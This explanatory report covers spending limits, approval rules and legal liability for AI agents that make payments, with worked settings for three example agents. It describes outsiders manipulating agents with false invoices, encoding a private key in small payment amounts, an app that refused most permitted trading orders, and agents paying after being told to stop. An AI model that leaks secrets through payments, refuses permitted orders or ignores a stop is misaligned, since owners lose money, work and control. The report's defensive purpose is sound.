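The APEX experiment of April 2026 shows how a budget can appear to save money by refusing purchases the owner wants. Uddin and colleagues simulated a payment system modelled on India's UPI, in which every request cost $10. They ran six scripted scenarios twice, once with and once without a policy that limited spending to $10 per request and $100 a day. The table gives the results for one run of each scenario.

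| Scenario | Attempts | Spending without the policy | Spending with the policy | Success rate with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 20 | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| Requests that exceed the budget | 15 | $150 | $100 | 66.7% |
| Attack that reuses a proof of payment | 10 | $100 | $100 | 0% |
| Attack with a false proof of payment | 10 | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| Proof of payment used before it expires | 5 | $50 | $50 | 100% |
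| Repeated submission of one payment | 5 | $50 | $50 | 100% |

The policy cut total spending by 27.3%, from $550 to $400. But $100 of the $150 saving came from the ordinary requests, because the budget ran out after the first ten.

Uddin and colleagues report a 52.8% success rate for legitimate requests, but that figure is the plain average of all six percentages in the table, including those for two attacks that were supposed to fail. The policy let through 30 of the 45 legitimate requests, or two thirds. All 45 succeeded without the policy.

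These results were inevitable, since a $100 budget covers ten $10 requests no matter how many the agent needs. The experiment confirms that the software enforced its budget on one computer with simulated money, but it provides no evidence that $100 was a good amount. A fall in spending is a poor measure of success, because a cap of zero would have cut spending by 100%. An owner should also count the blocked purchases that they would have approved.

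A tight budget also favours whatever the agent asks for first. Uddin and colleagues describe an ideal policy that chooses the most valuable set of purchases the budget can cover, but APEX accepts requests in order until the money runs out. If the research firm's agent spent all of a shared budget on marginal data in the morning, it couldn't buy a dataset that afternoon, even if it needed one to finish a report. Separate caps for data requests and datasets prevent this.

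### What companies and practitioners suggest

In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin suggests letting an agent spend up to $100 a day without confirmation. He considers this limit reasonable if the owner's goal is to avoid large losses. Riskier actions would need both the human and the AI model to agree, in the hope that they make different mistakes. The human could overrule the model, but only after a delay or some extra effort.

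Buterin also wants limits on the number of transactions, their amounts and the data attached to them, because a manipulated agent could use payments to leak its owner's secrets. A dollar cap does little to prevent this. USDC has six decimal places, so a payment of up to one cent can take any of 10,000 values. Twenty such payments, totaling at most 20 cents, could encode a private key.

Wallet companies publish very different limits. Some are defaults or recommendations, while others are only examples that show developers how to write a command. The last column assumes that nobody intervenes for 30 days and that the wallet has enough money.

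| Source | Limit | Reason given | Most an attacker could take in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, default | $100 a month | None | $100 |
| Circle, example from October 2026 | $100 per payment, $500 a day, $2,000 a week and $5,000 a month | None | $5,000 |
| Buterin | $100 a day without confirmation | Avoids large losses | $3,000 |
| Fireblocks, recommendation | $1 or less per x402 payment, plus an hourly or daily cap | Fits a single small payment | Depends on the cap the owner chooses |
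| Coinbase, example for developers | 1 cent per payment and 5 cents in 24 hours | None | $1.50 |

All of these amounts are judgements, and nobody appears to have run a trial comparing them with higher or lower limits. Circle's default is $100 a month, while Buterin's proposal is $100 a day, which allows 30 times as much spending. The research firm would reach Circle's limit on its 13th working day from data requests alone. Buterin's limit would never interrupt the firm's ordinary purchases, but the firm could lose $700 between weekly checks if the wallet held that much.

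Other products let the owner set the limit. Coinbase's *FAQ* for its agent wallet gives examples of 5 cents per payment and $5 per session. A session cap limits a day's loss only if something also limits the number of sessions.

Coinbase lets the owner of a trading agent set a maximum for each order and for any 24-hour period. If the owner sets neither, Coinbase doesn't cap the orders. According to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026), the company announced these controls on 11 November, five months after it launched the product.

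MetaMask asks the owner to set a 24-hour limit at the first transaction, and again whenever a transaction would exceed the limit. An owner who wants that transaction to go through may set the limit too high, so it is better to work out the amount beforehand. Raising the limit requires approval with a second factor in MetaMask's Guard Mode but not in its Beast Mode, so Beast Mode is a poor choice for an owner who is relying on the limit.

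### Three complete settings

The settings below apply the worst-case formula to three agents. The amounts are illustrative, and each owner would replace them with figures from their own trial.

| | Research firm's data agent | Household shopping agent | Company treasury agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss the owner could bear | $200 | $300 | $100,000 |
| Ordinary unattended spending | $40 a week on data, plus a $40 dataset in most weeks | Two repeat orders a week, about $90 in all | 40 small invoices a day, about $25,000 in all |
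| Money within reach | $130, which the owner tops up on Mondays | $250 on a prepaid card, which a parent tops up | $100,000, with automatic top-ups |
| Period cap | $60 in any 24 hours | $120 in any seven days | $50,000 in any 24 hours |
| Largest unattended payment | $0.05 for data, $50 for a dataset | $60 | $2,500 |
| Permitted recipients | Five listed sellers | The usual grocer and pharmacy | Suppliers whose accounts staff have confirmed by phone |
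| Checks | Every Monday | Every Sunday | Every working morning, before payments start |
| Worst-case loss | $130 | $120, or $250 if nobody checks for three weeks | $50,000 |

#### The data agent

The $60 daily cap alone would allow a loss of $420 in a week, but the agent can't lose more than its $130 balance. The balance covers a week of data requests and two $40 datasets, with $10 to spare. If the owner forgets to check one Monday, the agent runs out of money and the worst-case loss stays at $130.

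#### The household agent

The household could start with a 12-week trial in which it approves every purchase, as ChatGPT Wallet requires. If repeat orders cost $108 in the most expensive week, a weekly cap of $120 would cover most weeks. The agent should ask before using a new shop or spending more than $60 on an order. It should also ask before changing the delivery address, because a thief could otherwise have ordinary groceries sent elsewhere.

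If the family goes away for three weeks without checking, the weekly cap would allow an attacker to spend $360 in total. The prepaid card lowers that to $250, which the family could afford to lose, while an ordinary credit card with an $8,000 limit would not lower it.

#### The treasury agent

The company keeps most of its money in a wallet that needs several human signatures, and its agent pays small invoices from a separate wallet. The agent paid at most $41,000 in a day during a 60-day trial, so a daily cap of $50,000 should rarely interrupt it. A person must approve larger invoices and first payments to new accounts.

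The weekend is the main danger. If staff check at 9 a.m. on Friday and not again until 9 a.m. on Monday, an attacker has 72 hours and could take $150,000, since the automatic top-ups keep refilling the wallet. Reducing the daily cap to $33,000 would keep the worst case just under $100,000, but it would also block payments on busy days. The company can instead allow unattended payments only during working hours and only after that morning's check. An attacker who takes over on Friday can then spend no more than $50,000 before somebody looks at the account. This restriction disrupts little, since few suppliers expect payment on a Sunday.

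### Raising and lowering limits

An owner needs to set two limits for each agent, a ceiling based on the loss the owner could bear and a working limit based on what the agent needs. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues that a good record can justify more authority below a fixed ceiling but should not raise the ceiling. A fixed ceiling makes sense for payments because an agent's good record doesn't help its owner afford a loss. For claims about security, the paper also calls for evidence from outside the agent, such as an independent audit or a test that the agent cannot run on itself.

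The research firm could use these rules:

| Event | Change | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment in 20 working days matches something the firm wanted, and a cap blocked at least two purchases it would have approved | Raise that cap by up to half, without letting the worst case exceed the ceiling | The owner |
| The same clean record, but no wanted purchases blocked | None | Nobody |
| A payment matches no order or task | Return to the trial limits | Software, or anyone at the firm |
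| The agent gets a new model | Return to the trial limits and start a new 20-day count | Software |
| The firm checks less often, or could no longer bear the same loss | Lower the ceiling | The owner |

Under the second row, an agent with a clean record doesn't keep getting higher limits once its current limits meet its needs. Higher limits would add risk without allowing any more useful work.

Under these rules, only a person can raise a limit, but software can lower one immediately. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) and *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) propose the same arrangement for agents in general. Both designs also grant autonomy separately for each skill, so an agent could buy data freely while a person still approved every dataset.

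Correct payments don't show that the owner got good value. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, GPT-6 Astra passed 79 of 80 payment tasks and made no payment or budget errors, but its research answers earned only 69% of the available credit. The research firm should therefore check whether the purchased data improved its reports before letting the agent buy more.

#### After a change of model

An old model's record doesn't carry over to a new one, even from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, differed on repeat charges. The app around the model matters too. Coinbase found that Claude's desktop app refused most trading orders that its web version placed. Claude asked for confirmation before placing an order, while ChatGPT placed it straight away. Some less capable models also chose the wrong product.

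*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists changes to prompts, tools and memory among the reasons to reconsider an agent's authority. Repeating the full trial after every change would be impractical, since an agent that changed every two weeks would never complete the 20 working days required. After a small edit to the prompt, the firm could run a few test purchases, including a repeat charge and an inflated price, and keep the existing limits if the agent handles them correctly. A new model or payment tool should get the full trial.

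When the research firm changes models, it could cut the wallet's balance from $130 to $50 and have the bookkeeper approve each dataset. The agent would still have enough for a week of data requests, and the worst-case loss would fall to $50. If the new model made twice as many requests, it would reach the $12 data cap on its first day, and the firm could find out why before deciding whether to pay for the extra requests.

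## Who bears the loss when an agent misspends?

The worst-case figures in the previous section are for an owner who bears the whole loss. Owners nearly always do when the payment is in stablecoins, but with a card or bank payment, a bank or seller may have to bear some of it. Who bears the loss depends largely on what went wrong. An agent may stay within every limit and still buy something its owner didn't want, such as $58 of groceries under a $60 cap. An outsider may manipulate the agent into paying a thief, or a human co-signer may approve a bad payment. The table shows who would probably bear the loss under current US law.

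| What went wrong | Consumer's bank account or debit card | Business's bank transfer | Stablecoin wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeded its instructions but not its limits | The consumer | The business | The owner |
| An outsider manipulated the agent | Unsettled, but mostly the bank if the outsider stole the login | The business, if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure | The owner |
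| A person approved the payment | Usually the consumer | The business | The owner |

### US consumers

Regulation E covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from American consumers' accounts. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guidance on it, *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. Consumers who report such a transfer in time bear only a limited share of the loss. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* gives typical maximums of $50 for credit cards, which have their own rules, and $500 for debit cards. A family that lost $3,000 to a thief with stolen debit card details and reported it in time would therefore get back at least $2,500.

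The family has much less protection when the person who overspends is someone it trusted. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* covers a consumer who gives a relative or co-worker a card or password and permission to make transfers. If that person exceeds the permission, the consumer is fully liable until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. A parent who lends a cousin a debit card for $60 of groceries bears the whole loss if the cousin spends $300.

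This exception doesn't apply if someone obtained the card or password through fraud or robbery, or if a thief hacked a company that the consumer had trusted with their account details. Carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, doesn't increase the consumer's liability.

#### Does an AI agent count as someone else?

Regulation E, in the copy published by Lexaris, defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A bank could argue that the agent is only a tool, like a web browser, so the consumer initiated the transfer and it can't be unauthorised. It could also argue that the consumer gave the password to the company that runs the agent, which is an organisation, so the exception for trusted people applies. Under both arguments, the consumer bears the loss if the agent merely exceeds its instructions, but only the second clearly lets the consumer end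 their liability by notifying the bank.

Manipulation is harder to classify. The CFPB's examples of unauthorised transfers include a payment by a thief who hacks a consumer's phone and uses its mobile wallet. A fraudster who takes over an agent's controls does much the same thing, so the consumer would have a good claim. But a fraudster who sends the agent a false invoice never has the password or the controls. The consumer could argue that the fraudster really initiated the payment, and the bank could reply that the consumer's own agent made a mistake.

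Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* treats liability between customers and banks as largely settled, because a user who hands over credentials is responsible for what follows. That seems right when an agent exceeds its instructions, but too confident when an outsider has manipulated it. *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026) reports that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law. In November, a Treasury nominee declined to take a position when a senator asked her who should be responsible for a rogue agent's transfer, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

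#### If the consumer approved the payment

Approving a payment usually weakens a consumer's later claim against the bank, because the consumer helped initiate it. La Nación's *Wells Fargo hace un movimiento importante para enviar dinero desde EE.UU* (2025) reports that Wells Fargo's terms do not treat a transfer the customer makes as unauthorised, even if someone tricked them into making it.

Credit card holders have more grounds to dispute a payment. Under the rules that Mondaq describes, they can contest a purchase that didn't arrive as agreed, even if they authorised it, and the seller usually bears the loss. A household is therefore better off giving its agent a credit card with a low limit than access to the family's current account.

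Who bears the loss can also depend on the type of transfer. *BofA Ruling Opens Door To EFTA Online Wire Fraud Claims* (Dryhurst and Mezzino, 2026) describes a Bank of America customer who took a video call from someone posing as bank staff. The caller took control of the customer's phone and moved $106,000 to another bank. Bank of America refused to reimburse the customer, saying the transfers were wires and the consumer law didn't cover them. The ruling may make it easier for such customers to sue.

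### The bank terms of autumn 2026

Several large American banks changed their terms or policies after Meta launched its Muse assistant in September. Citi's online agreement has a new Section H, which cautions customers against using outside agents (Citi, 2026). If a customer gives an agent access, Citi considers everything the agent does authorised, and the customer is responsible for its errors and for actions beyond its authority, subject to applicable law. If the agent leaks the customer's login, Citi also considers any use of that login authorised.

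Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announced terms, effective 24 November, that let the bank treat an agent's requests as if they came directly from the customer and block some agents. Realtid's *Bankerna* adds that customers must keep proof that they withdrew an agent's permission, and remain liable until the bank learns of the withdrawal.

JPMorgan Chase has banned outside services from logging in with customers' details since 27 October, More reports in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*. According to Realtid, those terms also make customers who give an agent access bear all losses. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) instead gives 1 January 2027 as the date of the clause that makes an agent's actions authorised.

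Bank of America is limiting agents' access while it works out who should be liable, and wants a human to approve money leaving an account, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). PNC's December terms bar agents from making transactions unless the bank specifically permits them, as EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* reports.

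The banks have a commercial reason to be strict, because agents could move idle money to accounts that pay more interest. The Paypers reports that this could cost three of the largest banks $47 billion a year. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that reports of agents acting on their own do not establish widespread losses.

#### What the terms cannot change

A bank's contract cannot take away rights that federal law gives consumers, and the CFPB states that any agreement that tries to do so violates the law. Citi's terms on agents that exceed their instructions largely repeat the existing rule for trusted people. Its clause on leaked logins looks much weaker. If thieves steal a customer's login from the agent company's computers and empty the account, the transfers are unauthorised under the CFPB's 2021 guidance, whatever the customer agreed with Citi. The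 guidance doesn't mention AI agents, so a court might still rule differently.

Realtid cites a consultant who asks what happens if an agent keeps paying after a customer told it to stop, and the customer can prove it. Under the rule for trusted people, the customer remains liable until they notify the bank, even if they have already told the agent to stop. A customer who stops using an agent should therefore tell the bank in writing and change the password.

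#### The company behind the agent

A customer who can't recover the money from a bank might have a claim against the agent's provider. Mondaq considers the provider's liability the less settled question, because existing law doesn't specify who is responsible when an agent exceeds its authority. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register with it, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match the permission given and keep records. Following those rules protects a provider from Visa's penalties but not from customers' lawsuits, in which the records could help either side.

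### US businesses and two-person approval

Regulation E covers only accounts for personal, family or household use, so it doesn't protect the research firm. The firm's wire transfers come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a password followed by a code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment can bind the customer even if a thief ordered it.

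If the bank offered a reasonable security procedure, and the customer refused it and agreed in writing to be bound by payments made under another, the law treats the one the customer chose as reasonable too. The customer can't complain after a theft that the bank's protection was too weak.

A federal appeals court decided *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* in 2014. Choice Escrow, a Missouri company, held money for property sales. BancorpSouth offered it "dual control", under which one employee enters a transfer and another approves it with a separate login. Choice signed a waiver declining this, and declined it again after asking the bank about fraudulent transfers abroad. In March 2010, thieves stole an employee's login and sent $440,000 to an account in Cyprus.

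Choice argued that dual control was impractical because one of the two employees who could approve transfers was sometimes away, and that the bank should have noticed that the transfer was unusual. The court rejected both arguments, and Choice bore the loss.

The research firm would risk the same result if it turned off its bank's two-person approval so that the agent could pay suppliers at night. Article 4A has an exception for a customer who can prove that the thief didn't get in through the customer's staff or systems, but that would be hard to prove if the thief had taken over the firm's agent. If the agent paid the wrong supplier by mistake, the firm would probably have authorised the payment, so the quality of the security procedure wouldn't matter.

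Under dual control, the firm still bears the loss if a thief obtains both approvals and the bank follows the procedure. The main benefit is that requiring a second approval may stop the theft. The firm would also have a claim if the bank paid a thief without waiting for the second approval.

#### Approvals a firm may not have

Firms that require two signatures on payments may have less protection than they think. Under the May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement*, a two-signature requirement does not apply to electronic transfers. If a firm requires two people to sign a cheque, either of them, or an agent with either login, could therefore send the same amount online alone.

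Citi's terms, which also cover some small businesses, treat a customer who doesn't use the mobile app as declining an additional security procedure. A firm whose agent works only through the website might give up that protection without anyone deciding to. Citi's procedures also aren't meant to detect errors in an instruction, and the receiving bank may rely on the account number even if the name doesn't match.

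Who bears the loss also depends on whether the firm sets its spending limit with the bank or in the agent's prompt. Under Article 4A, a bank can hold a customer to a thief's payment only if it followed any written restriction it had accepted on the customer's payments. If the bank agreed to refuse transfers above $2,500 and then sent a thief $10,000, it would have trouble making the firm bear the loss. A limit in the agent's prompt gives no such protection. Citi accepts no duty to investigate even when an agent's actions conflict with the instructions the customer gave the agent.

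### The EU and the UK

Under the EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer bears at most €50. Unlike in the US, a customer can lose this protection through gross negligence, and a bank might argue that giving an agent a login was grossly negligent. The UK goes further. Since October 2024, its banks have had to reimburse most people whom a fraudster deceived into approving a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The scheme includes businesses with fewer than ten employees and low turnover, so a British firm the size of the research firm might qualify. The scheme doesn't cover payments an agent makes in stablecoins.

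### Stablecoin wallets

Regulation E generally covers accounts that a financial institution holds for a consumer, so it is a poor fit for a Safe account, which the key holders control themselves. The CFPB proposed in January 2025 to apply the regulation to some stablecoin accounts but withdrew the proposal that May. Safe publishes its wallet software without a warranty, so an owner who loses money through a bug can't expect Safe to replace it.

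Some companies have covered losses anyway. Bankr promised to reimburse its users after the May break-in, and Bybit replaced its customers' money after the 2025 theft. Both had an incentive to keep their customers, but no company has the same incentive to cover losses from the research firm's own wallet.

MetaMask reportedly covers losses of up to $10,000, which is more than the research firm's $130 worst case but only a fifth of the treasury agent's $50,000. Before relying on such cover, an owner should find out whether it applies to payments by an agent, whether the wallet's security checks must have cleared the payment, and whether an unwanted purchase from an honest seller counts as a loss.

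### Should liability change the approval threshold?

The break-even formula for reviews used one figure, L, for the share of a bad payment that the owner never gets back. But an owner may recover less after approving a payment than if nobody had approved it. Let Lᵤ be the unrecovered share without approval and Lₐ the share with it. Review then saves money when

A > c / (p·(Lᵤ − (1 − d)·Lₐ)),

provided that the expression in the outer brackets is positive. The second term inside it reflects the bad payments that the reviewer approves by mistake. These examples use a $2 review, a 1% chance of a bad payment and a reviewer who catches 80%. The recovery rates are invented.

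| Situation | Lost without approval (Lᵤ) | Lost with approval (Lₐ) | Break-even amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoins | 100% | 100% | $250 |
| Card purchase that the owner can dispute either way | 50% | 50% | $500 |
| Bank payment where approval ends the claim | 50% | 100% | $667 |
| Same, with stronger protection for unapproved payments | 20% | 100% | Never |

In the last row, a family would lose 20% of the value of bad payments if it reviewed no payments. If it reviewed every payment, it would miss 20% of the bad ones and recover nothing on them, so it would lose the same share and also spend time on reviews. Few families should count on that much protection for an agent's payments while the law is unsettled. Claims also take time, and three hours on a dispute, at $40 an hour, would cost more than a $100 refund.

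The *Choice Escrow* decision gives businesses a strong reason to accept two-person approval for large transfers. Even if a $440,000 transfer has a 0.1% chance of being fraudulent, a $2 review that catches 80% of bad payments would prevent an expected loss of $352. For small payments, the firm could put the agent's working budget in a separate bank account, have the bank agree in writing to enforce a limit on it, and keep two-person approval on the main account.
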